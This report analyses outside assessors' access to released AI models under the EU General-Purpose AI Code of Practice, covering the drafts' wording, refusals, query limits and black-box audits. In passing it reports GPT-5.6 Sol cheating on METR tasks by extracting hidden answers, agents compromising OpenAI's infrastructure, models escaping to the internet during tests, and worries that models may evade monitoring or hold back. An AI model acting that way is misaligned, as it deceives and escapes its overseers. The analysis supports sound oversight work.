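# Non-restrictive access to released AI models for independent assessors, and its rules of engagement

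## Why outsiders test AI models after release

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large AI models, and people outside those companies test the models for risks. A tester might check whether a model can break into a computer network, whether a determined user can get past its safety filters, or whether it cheats on the tasks people give it. The provider is the company that develops a model and makes it available. The assessor, which many sources call an "evaluator", is the person or organisation that tests the model from outside. A deployed model is a version that people outside the provider can already use.

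An assessor's findings depend heavily on what the provider lets them access. "Non-restrictive access", a phrase from a 2024 draft of European rules, roughly means access without limits on versions, topics, volume or publication that would distort or prevent an assessment. An ordinary customer's access is the natural baseline.

### What a customer sees

A model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some providers publish the weights, so assessors have little trouble getting access. For example, AISI, the AI Security Institute in the British science ministry, measured the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. The most capable models are closed-weight, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines as models that people can reach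 only through an API or similar means. An API lets software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was typical. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to open it over the following days to paying ChatGPT users, programmers using its API, and customers of Microsoft's cloud service Azure. These customers send text to the model and get text back, but they don't receive its weights.

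Several safety mitigations can affect a customer's request and the model's answer, and providers keep working on them. The provider, or the company that built the app, usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the customer's text. A classifier, a separate program that recognises dangerous requests, may block the request. The model may refuse because the provider trained it to. A second classifier may block the answer before the customer sees it, and monitoring systems may check the account's conversations for signs of misuse. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

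OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high risk. An assessor who spends a week sending hacking prompts looks much like the people such a system is meant to catch, and could end up testing a stricter model than most customers use.

Providers also hold versions that customers never see, such as a helpful-only version, which the provider has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested a similar version of Claude Opus 5.5, one with reduced safety training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, this version planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign more capably than the older Claude Opus 5 did. Such tests are meant to show what a model could do if somebody got past its refusals. Providers often hide or shorten the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before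 its answer. An assessor who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model failed at a task or held back.

Researchers classify access by depth. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. White-box access also covers the model's internals, and grey-box access lies between the two. Access to a helpful-only version still counts as black-box if the assessor can only send it prompts, so readers can tell little from the label alone about how much an assessor could find out.

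### Why the testing does not stop at release

Several providers let outsiders test models before release. Apollo Research (2026), a company that carries out such tests, points out that providers do so voluntarily. The advantage of testing at this stage is that a bad result can still delay the launch. If an assessor discovers a dangerous ability after release, customers already have access to it. If testing before release were thorough, there would be much less need for testing afterwards.

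Outside testing before release is mostly not thorough, mainly because assessors have too little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that the outside assessors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. It argues that assessors with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed, and so tend to find only the obvious problems. Access has improved somewhat. In September 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days. It used five tasks, concentrated on whether the model would speed up AI research, and did not try to judge the model's alignment (whether it has the aims and habits its developer intended).

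METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how much a short evaluation can leave uncertain. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated repeatedly, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR (2026) counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it left them out (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

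More time would probably help with a problem like that, since assessors could write tasks that are harder to cheat on, but it wouldn't solve it completely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of models already open to the public, and it also reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

The model that outsiders test before release may also differ from the released version. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations in it date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. Charnock and colleagues note that a provider can change a model significantly within 20 business days, which they consider a drawback of longer testing periods. Testing the released version avoids this problem, although the provider may still change the model after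 the test.

An AI product keeps changing after release. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it set the cyber classifiers to block more than it wanted them to in the long run, and described this as a temporary margin while it worked on reducing false alarms. An assessor who tested those filters in September measured a setting that Anthropic intended to change. Charnock and colleagues note that the software around a model, which lets it browse, run programs or work in repeated steps, can alter its performance considerably even when the model itself stays the same. Customers can build such software long after the last test before release.

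Users also try things that no tester thought of. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gives this as one reason to measure AI systems after deployment. It says somebody has to track unforeseen outputs and drift (gradual change in a system's behavior), and check that the system works reliably in real conditions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2024), listed flaws that independent researchers had already found, including weaknesses in languages with little training data and a wide range of jailbreaks.

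METR worries that training may teach future models to evade their provider's monitoring, and holds that checking for this takes deep access to internal systems. Testing a released model through an API would not settle the question, however few restrictions applied.

### Four kinds of assessor

Government institutes have some of the widest access. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results for two OpenAI models that were already public. AISI tested them on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, which had stronger security controls than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do. A member of the public who asked for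 the same help would encounter those safeguards.

An organisation under contract works on terms it negotiates with the provider. The clearest current example is METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without guardrails), the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, and testing a released model generally has the same advantage.

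Some researchers join a programme that a provider runs. They apply or the provider invites them, and the provider decides whom to admit. The newest is OpenAI's programme for embedded evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that staff from four organisations will take part, with access to some internal models and some employees. That is much more access than the older and more common kind of programme provides, which lets approved researchers use the models for their own studies.

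Everybody else has an ordinary account, which is enough for a good deal of useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the group's standard for an employee. A test like this needs little from the provider, because the tasks are harmless and assessors judge the finished work.

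### What the ordinary account lacks

Testing becomes difficult when the subject is dangerous. Suppose a researcher asks a model for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal or a poor answer. The model may be unable to help, it may be withholding help it could give, or a filter may have intervened. These can look the same from an ordinary account. AISI could rule out the filters because they were off, and METR could read Sol's reasoning. Customers usually can't do either, so Charnock and colleagues think that testing only the commercial version cannot reliably show what a model can do.

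Providers also cap how many requests an account may send, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, an assessor needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and far more to estimate the rate precisely. Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to keep access to a model after newer ones replace it, since otherwise nobody can repeat the test.

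Then there is information, which I suspect outsiders underrate.

METR (2026) had API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning, for 10 business days, but its own tests only supplemented the main evidence. Anthropic supplied that evidence, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Customers get only as much of this kind of information as the provider chooses to publish. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, had already made the same distinction in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), which separates evaluations that outsiders can do unaided from those that need a system's documentation, data, code or models.

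Finally, an ordinary account may not include permission to test the model. Researchers at the Knight First Amendment Institute found in 2024 that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others often prohibited this kind of research, and that people who did it risked losing their accounts.

An ordinary account is useful because it shows the product as the public gets it, with the filters on, and assessors don't need to be on good terms with the provider to open one. To learn both what a model can do and what a customer can get out of it, an assessor needs both the ordinary version and one without safeguards.

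### The European rules

The EU's AI Act turned testing by outsiders from a matter of goodwill into one of regulation. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, while providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers monitoring after release, as part of which signatories commit to giving independent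 external assessors free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety constraints.

That commitment raises three questions. The first is what non-restrictive access includes, in terms of model versions, volume of use, information and freedom to publish. The second is which safeguards should protect the assessors and which should protect against them. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards, so the need for some protection is real. The third question, in which providers have an evident interest, is whether requiring them to grant such access makes their models and secrets less secure. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has studied the risks of third-party access to closed models both before and after release.

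## What "non-restrictive access" means in the EU Code of Practice

The final Code does not contain the phrase "non-restrictive access". The independent experts whom the European Commission appointed to write the Code used it in their second draft and replaced it in their third. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates those drafts to 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The change was a step back in some respects, but the later texts also give assessors access to versions of a model with few or no safety mitigations. The original phrase probably did not cover this access, which may well matter more for testing dangerous abilities.

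### Measure 16.2 of the second draft

The experts wrote separate measures for outside assessment before and after release. Most of the argument was about testing before release. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the first draft called for such tests although the AI Act did not provide for outside audits, and providers feared that the rule would become a system of pre-approval. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) notes that few respondents had objected to the earlier version of the measure on testing after release, so the experts mainly added detail to it.

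Under the resulting Measure 16.2, a signatory (a company that has signed the Code) would make sure that outside assessors explore its model for systemic risks once the model is on the market. If the model is closed, the signatory would also set up a safe harbour, a promise not to punish assessors who keep to the rules. As part of this, it would facilitate "secure and non-restrictive access to deployed models", subject to rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. The draft defines none of these terms, so readers have to infer their meaning from context.

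"Secure" seems to protect both the provider and the assessor. The next sentence of the measure calls for balancing robust evaluation against the integrity and confidentiality of "the models and evaluation environments". The model belongs to the provider, but the evaluation environment (test questions, simulated networks, logs) is often the assessor's work. If a provider could read an assessor's unpublished questions, the answers might end up in the next model's training data, which would make the test worthless.

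"Non-restrictive" access can't mean access without any conditions, since the sentence that uses the term also adds some. Signatories would not restrict assessors or what they publish, provided the findings go through responsible disclosure, which means telling the provider about a flaw before telling the public. The measure also counts releasing a model under a free and open-source licence as "another way to provide such access". Anyone who has downloaded an open model can ask it anything, as often as their hardware allows, and can alter it and keep it. If that is the standard, an API account that bans hacking prompts or allows a few hundred requests a day falls well short. A provider could reply that open release is only one sufficient way to comply, and that the draft never made it the standard. The text supports either reading, which is a weakness in a rule that companies are supposed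 to follow.

The word "deployed" limits access the most. It excludes models that a provider uses only internally, and possibly those it has shown to a few partners. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reported that the AI Office held talks with Anthropic in 2026 about its Mythos model, which was not yet open to the general public, but did not get access. An independent assessor relying on Measure 16.2 would probably not have gotten access either.

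A deployed model also has its refusals and filters switched on, and Measure 16.2 does not mention a helpful-only version. The more natural reading is that non-restrictive access leaves the filters on, because a model without them is arguably no longer the deployed one, although one could argue that a filter is itself a restriction and should be switched off. On the more natural reading, even an assessor with the freest access would often be unable to tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to do it.

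"Subject to" makes the access conditional, so a lot depends on who writes the conditions. The draft does not specify who establishes the "established" rules of engagement, but under its indicators, the signatory documents them. A provider could write quite narrow rules and still claim to comply. The main check would be guidance from the AI Office.

### The six proposed indicators

The drafters attached six "potential" key performance indicators, signs by which one could tell whether a signatory was keeping its commitment:

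- The signatory has written down and put into practice, or published, its access protocols, including rules of engagement, disclosure principles and reporting requirements.
- It runs bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) with clear criteria, payment in money or computing time, and guarantees against retaliation.
- Assessors get access within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances.
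- Assessors may publish after a 60-day notice period if they follow the disclosure rules.
- The signatory includes all independent test results in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks that it sends to the AI Office.
- A safe-harbour policy protects assessors who act in good faith and follow the rules from legal or financial consequences.

The 30-day limit would have changed the most. Under it, an assessor could request access and the provider would have to answer, whereas providers usually chose whom to invite, and largely still do. The indicators do not specify how many queries an assessor may send to the model, which versions the assessor may test or what the access costs. The drafters described the indicators as preliminary and open to revision.

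### Microsoft's objection and the case for stronger duties

Microsoft objected to the phrase in a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025), which argues that giving assessors time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request would go far beyond norms that were still evolving. Under those norms, providers gave selected assessors access under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. Microsoft Deutschland, the company's German subsidiary, sent the paper to the economics ministry in Berlin on 10 February 2025. It also filed the paper in the German parliament's lobby register under its entry on the AI Act, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024).

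The objection described industry practice accurately. It is weaker as an argument against the measure, because a rule that required only what companies already did would have little point. It also doesn't address the second half of the disputed sentence, which made the access subject to rules and safeguards.

Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise other approaches to outside assessment after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties. These are useful, and the second draft already encouraged bug bounties. But responsible disclosure and bug bounties begin with a flaw someone has found, so they don't help an assessor measure how capable a model is or establish that it lacks a feared ability. External research could do that if the researchers had suitable access, but that access is what is in dispute.

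Microsoft made a better argument in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (April 2025). It argued that a code requiring outside assessment exceeds the AI Act, because Recital 114, part of the explanatory text before the articles, allows providers to test internally or externally. Microsoft added that expert assessors were few, that the science of evaluation was young, and that money spent on mandatory outside tests would come out of limited budgets for managing risk. It wanted outside assessment to be optional both before and after release, and it wanted the Code to stop emphasising white-box and grey-box access.

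The legal point has some force, but signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may show in some other way that it complies with the Act. However, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers get.

Civil-society groups argued the opposite, though mostly about testing before release. The European think tank interface (2025) called stringent third-party assessments vital for the integrity of safety processes and for citizens' rights, and argued that the assurance they provide would also help European innovation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models, which power thousands of applications, to vehicle engines. It said regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle built around it. The institute thought the third draft had weaker safeguards than the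 first but made outside assessment harder to avoid than the second did.

These arguments apply only partly to released models. A test after release can't delay the launch, but it can still provide assurance. The engine comparison arguably gets stronger once the engine is in thousands of vehicles. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that, at any stage, assessors who need a developer's goodwill to see its next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would upset the developer. Unlike Microsoft's alternatives, an enforceable claim to access would reduce that pressure.

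### What the third draft changed

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that unnamed stakeholders were concerned about the wording "non-restrictive access to deployed models". In response, it clarifies that API access would be enough and that providers could set stricter admission criteria for more sensitive models.

The new text, Measure II.11.2, was much more concrete. Signatories would run a research programme with API access to models as customers get them, and also to models "without certain mitigations", such as helpful-only versions or base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). Assessors doing non-commercial, legitimate research on systemic risks would receive free research API credits. Signatories would publish their criteria for judging applications and would not store and analyse the assessors' inputs and outputs without permission.

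The drafters removed a broad adjective and added a version of the model that Measure 16.2 had not mentioned. Someone who wants to know whether a model can help with a biological weapon should prefer the change, but someone who wants to study an ordinary product at very large scale might not, because the drafters didn't specify the size of the credits and commercial work didn't qualify for them.

The third draft also dropped the 30-day deadline for granting access. It has no performance indicators, partly because some stakeholders had misread them as compulsory. The draft was stricter with providers than the December text about the publication of findings. Providers' disclosure procedures could delay publication for at most 30 days, unless publishing would significantly increase systemic risk, while the old indicator had a 60-day notice period.

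### Measure 3.5 of the final Code

The final *Code of Practice* (2025) moves outsiders' access after release from its own commitment into Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring. This monitoring is meant to show whether a model's risks have become unacceptable and whether the provider needs to update its Model Report. Signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators "adequate free access" to particular versions of the model.

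Nobody has specified how many assessors make an "adequate number". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" (roughly, suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk) but not "adequate". The plural suggests more than one assessor. The number may differ between versions of a model, so a provider could give fifty people access to the customer's version and three access to the version without safeguards.

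Signatories must provide access to the most capable version on the market "with regard to the systemic risk", so which version they must provide depends on the risk being assessed. The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a provider sells a variant with extra hacking tools, that variant is probably the one to test for cyber offence, even if another scores higher on general knowledge.

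Assessors also get this version's chain of thought, "if available". These words probably mean that the reasoning exists and the provider can retrieve it, though a provider might read them as "if customers can see it". That reading would make the clause nearly pointless, because assessors could then read the reasoning from an ordinary account. It also fits poorly with another part of the same measure, which recommends monitoring hidden chains of thought precisely because third parties cannot see them.

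Assessors should also get the version that corresponds to the marketed one but has the fewest safety mitigations for the risk in question, along with its chain of thought. The Code gives the helpful-only version as an example, "if it exists". A provider that never made one does not seem to have to build one for assessors, but it would still have to give them whatever version it has with the fewest mitigations, which might be the ordinary model with its classifiers switched off.

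Measure 3.5 does not mention access to a model's internals. For evaluations that are part of a full risk assessment, such as the one before release, Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activations and raw output scores, relevant training data and earlier test results. It also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. An assessor could argue that "adequate" access after release includes some of this, but the text does not say whether it does. Charnock and colleagues similarly complain that the Code does not spell out what "appropriate" access for outside evaluations means in practice, so they propose a preliminary set of access levels.

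#### The exemption

A signatory does not have to give this access if its model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to the same risk, which it judges by comparing the model with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published, or have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well enough, which the Code assumes if the signatory developed it. It must have no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

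The new model then has to meet three conditions. First, the provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, no known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

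Suppose a provider has assessed its flagship model and then releases a smaller, cheaper one. If the smaller model scores lower throughout and has the same safeguards, the provider is exempt from giving assessors access to it for that risk. A new flagship with clearly higher scores would not qualify for the exemption. At the current pace of progress, the exemption should rarely cover the models that people worry about most. But a provider could describe a moderately better model as a minor update, and outsiders can't easily check that claim if the exemption has denied them access.

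Before release, a signatory that searches early for a qualified outside evaluator and finds none may go ahead without one, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account. The Code has no such exemption for monitoring after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the exemption as covering both, but it appears in Appendix 3.5, which governs formal model evaluations, and not in the separate Measure 3.5, which governs monitoring after release. A signatory with few applicants could still argue that a very small number of assessors was "adequate" in the circumstances.

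#### How the provider delivers access

The Code lets the provider give access, "as appropriate", by offering an API, letting assessors work on its premises, lending them hardware, or publishing the weights. The second and third drafts counted only open-source release as an alternative to arranged access. The final text is more lenient, because publishing the weights under any licence is enough.

Most assessors would expect access through an API. Working on the provider's premises suits versions that the provider would rather not expose to the internet, but it limits who can take part and for how long. The choice appears to be the provider's. An assessor who objected would have to argue that the means of access was not appropriate or that the resulting access was not adequate.

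### Does "free" mean unpaid or unhindered?

"Free access" can mean access without charge or access without obstacles, and the glossary does not define "free". The Code is officially published only in English, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so lawyers can't resolve the ambiguity by comparing language versions, as they often do with EU texts.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code, but its method is useful here. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose of the provision. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should be read so that it has some practical effect.

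On the wording alone, "free" in "adequate free access" makes more sense as "at no charge" than as "unhindered", because access that is only adequate already has limits.

The surrounding text mostly supports reading "free" as "free of charge". Signatories may choose among applicants and apply security measures, which differ by version, so access is not free of hindrances. The phrase "including transport", which the Code attaches to access on the premises, may also show that the drafters were thinking about assessors' expenses. The Code does use "free" in the other sense elsewhere, as when the glossary requires an independent evaluator to be free from the signatory's control. But the drafting history seems decisive, because the third draft had "free research API credits", where "free" can only mean free of charge, and the drafters had already dropped "non-restrictive" by then.

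The purpose of the measure gives some support to reading "free" as "unrestricted". An assessor whose account costs nothing but blocks every question about pathogens could not judge whether the model's biological risks are acceptable. But the word "adequate" can deal with that problem. So "free" probably means unpaid, and an assessor who runs into obstacles would do better to argue that the access is inadequate. The Code requires signatories to read its safety chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office, so such guidance could settle the point.

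The three texts compare as follows.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Measure 16.2 | Measure II.11.2 | Measure 3.5 |
| Kind of access | "Secure and non-restrictive" | API access through a research programme | "Adequate free access" by API, on the premises, on lent hardware or through published weights |
| Versions | Deployed models | Models as marketed, and models without certain mitigations | Most capable marketed version for each risk, and the matching version with the fewest mitigations |
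| Chain of thought | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included if available |
| Cost to the assessor | Not mentioned | Free credits for non-commercial research | Probably none |
| Deadline for granting access | 30 days (proposed indicator) | None | None |
| Longest normal wait before publication | 60 days (proposed indicator) | 30 days | 30 business days |
| Provider's use of test data | Not mentioned for tests after release | No storing and analysing without permission | Only to assess and mitigate systemic risk; no training without permission |
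| Exempt models | None | None | Similarly safe or safer models |

A late change gave providers thirty business days, or about six weeks, which restored some of the time that the third draft had taken from them. Another restored their right to look at assessors' results without asking, as long as they do so to assess or reduce systemic risk. An assessor who wants to keep test questions secret now depends on the ban on training and on whatever else the provider agrees to.

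### Who has to follow it

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the voluntary Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 28 signatories as of April 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 3.5. Most of the 28 are smaller firms to which the measure does not apply, because the chapter covers only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

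Microsoft thus signed a Code containing a duty it had wanted to make optional. Google also signed with reservations, writing in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it remained concerned the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the Code by January 2026. Whether a provider signs matters a great deal to assessors of closed models, but makes little difference for models whose weights anyone can download. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but the promise of access for outsiders is in the Code. A provider that has not signed must satisfy the AI Office in some other way, which need not involve independent assessors after release.

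Signing does not prove compliance either. The Code describes adherence as a guide that "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a stronger claim, that signatories who comply gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers enforce the Act, so a signatory that ignored Measure 3.5 would mainly lose its easiest proof that it meets the Act's requirements and would have to find another.

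The AI Office has started enforcement with formal requests for information, the first of which it sent on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office is also still deciding which evaluators it will regard as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence that was under development in October.

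It is unclear whether any signatory has published the selection criteria that Measure 3.5 requires, or has admitted an assessor under it. The access that providers have announced came about in other ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access, and links this to a commitment Anthropic made the month before and to a White House accord on superintelligence. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, models with fewer mitigations and, in some cases, direct access to the chain of thought. This access is at least as deep as Measure 3.5 calls for. But OpenAI's early checkpoints were for testing before release, and Anthropic's arrangement is with an organisation it had already worked with for a year. Measure 3.5 would have providers publish criteria and consider applications, which could let in assessors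 they do not already know.

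## How limits on access change what an assessor can find

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, an assessor would get a model's most capable public version and the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. Whether that is enough depends on what the assessor wants to establish. Most limits on access lead to false negatives, which Charnock and colleagues define as dangerous capabilities that exist but go undetected. Some lead to false positives, because an assessor who can't repeat a test or see what the model trained on may overestimate the model's capabilities.

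### Refusals and filters

Suppose an assessor gives a model 100 tasks that test a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. The model refuses 60 tasks, solves 30 and fails at 10. The share of tasks it is able to solve could be anywhere from 30%, if it could have solved none of those it refused, to 90%, if it could have solved all of them.

Excluding the refused tasks gives 30 out of 40, or 75%, which is accurate only if those tasks are about as hard as the others. They may well be the hardest, since models tend to refuse what looks most dangerous. Counting refusals as failures gives 30%, which is a fair estimate of what a user gets by asking once, but not of what somebody could get after finding a way past the refusals.

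The width of the range equals the share of tasks that the model refuses, so testing more tasks doesn't narrow it. With 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, the range would still run from 30% to 90%. As providers get better at making models refuse, ordinary accounts become less useful for measuring what the models can do.

A helpful-only version would mostly settle the question. If it solved 12 of the 60 refused tasks and matched the ordinary version on the other 40, the model's ability would be 42%, with a sampling error of about 10 points either way. Some doubt would remain, because the two versions had different training and may not be equally able. An assessor without a helpful-only version can try jailbreaks. If a jailbreak works, it turns a refusal into a result. Otherwise the range stays as wide as before. The score then also depends on the assessor's skill at jailbreaking.

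Filters make this worse, because a single classifier may cause nearly all the refusals, and an attacker who defeats it can then get answers to nearly everything that was refused. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be able to switch classifiers off and, with deeper access, to see each classifier's response. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its American counterpart CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, and details such as classifier scores and known vulnerabilities.

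### The number of requests and their price

An assessor needs many requests to show that a model almost never does something. If the model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which this chance is 5%. For small p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

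An assessor who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300, and the assessor would need about 17,000 more trials without a failure to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

How long this takes depends on the provider's limits and prices. The table uses an illustrative limit of 1,000 requests a day and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It compares short questions with agent tasks, in which the model takes many steps and each step is a request.

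| | Short question | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per trial | 1 | 200 |
| Tokens per trial | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Requests for 30,000 trials | 30,000 | 6 million |
| Time at 1,000 requests a day | 30 days | About 16 years |
| Cost | $600 | $300,000 |

The cost of testing a model on short questions is trivial and the daily request limit is a nuisance, but both are prohibitive for agent tasks. The assessor would need 300,000 requests a day to finish the agent tasks in 20 days.

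Sums like $300,000 are realistic. METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which AI agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, it estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of tokens at API prices, which OpenAI paid for. METR acknowledges more generally that AI companies have provided it with access and tokens. Few academics could afford a test on that scale, so an offer of free access means little until the provider specifies how much usage it covers.

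The 3/n rule also has limits that a larger budget doesn't remove. The trials must be independent and resemble the use that the claim is about, so 30,000 rewordings of one question aren't enough. The bound also doesn't apply to a determined attacker, who searches for a prompt that works instead of drawing prompts at random.

Deeper access can reduce the number of requests an assessor needs. Grey-box access may include log-probabilities, from which an assessor can calculate how likely the model was to produce each token. When the model must answer yes or no, one request can reveal a 1-in-10,000 chance of a yes, which would otherwise take tens of thousands of requests to estimate. Charnock and colleagues suggest this as a partial remedy for short test periods. It works less well for long answers, because a model can word a harmful answer in too many ways.

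### The case against black-box audits

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024). It argues that audits miss too much when they rely on black-box access and limited documentation, which is what outside audits of the leading closed models had used until then, as far as was publicly known.

The main argument against relying on black-box access is that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anybody could try. Assessors have to guess which ones matter, and they easily miss jailbreaks that nobody has thought of, or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). They also can't study a system's parts separately. Their choice of prompts biases the results, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

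With white-box access, an assessor can see gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number inside the model would change its output. A computer can use them to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, which is much more efficient than trying prompts by hand. The assessor can also look for knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers by inspecting its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on data the assessor chooses, can bring out dormant abilities.

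Casper and colleagues also described "de facto white-box" access, under which an assessor may run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights. This matters for the security debate because an assessor can then study a model in depth without possessing it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It pointed out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, avoid some of the risks of stronger access and reflect how the system would behave in practice. It left open when an audit needs more access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The point about practice is a good one, because some white-box attacks alter a model's internal state directly, which no customer of a closed model can do. A successful attack of this kind may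 be better evidence of what a thief could do with stolen weights than of how the product behaves.

Casper and colleagues could offer little direct evidence from leading closed models, because outsiders lacked the access needed to produce it. This had hardly changed two years later, in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues wrote that white-box access had proved most useful on open models and that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed ones.

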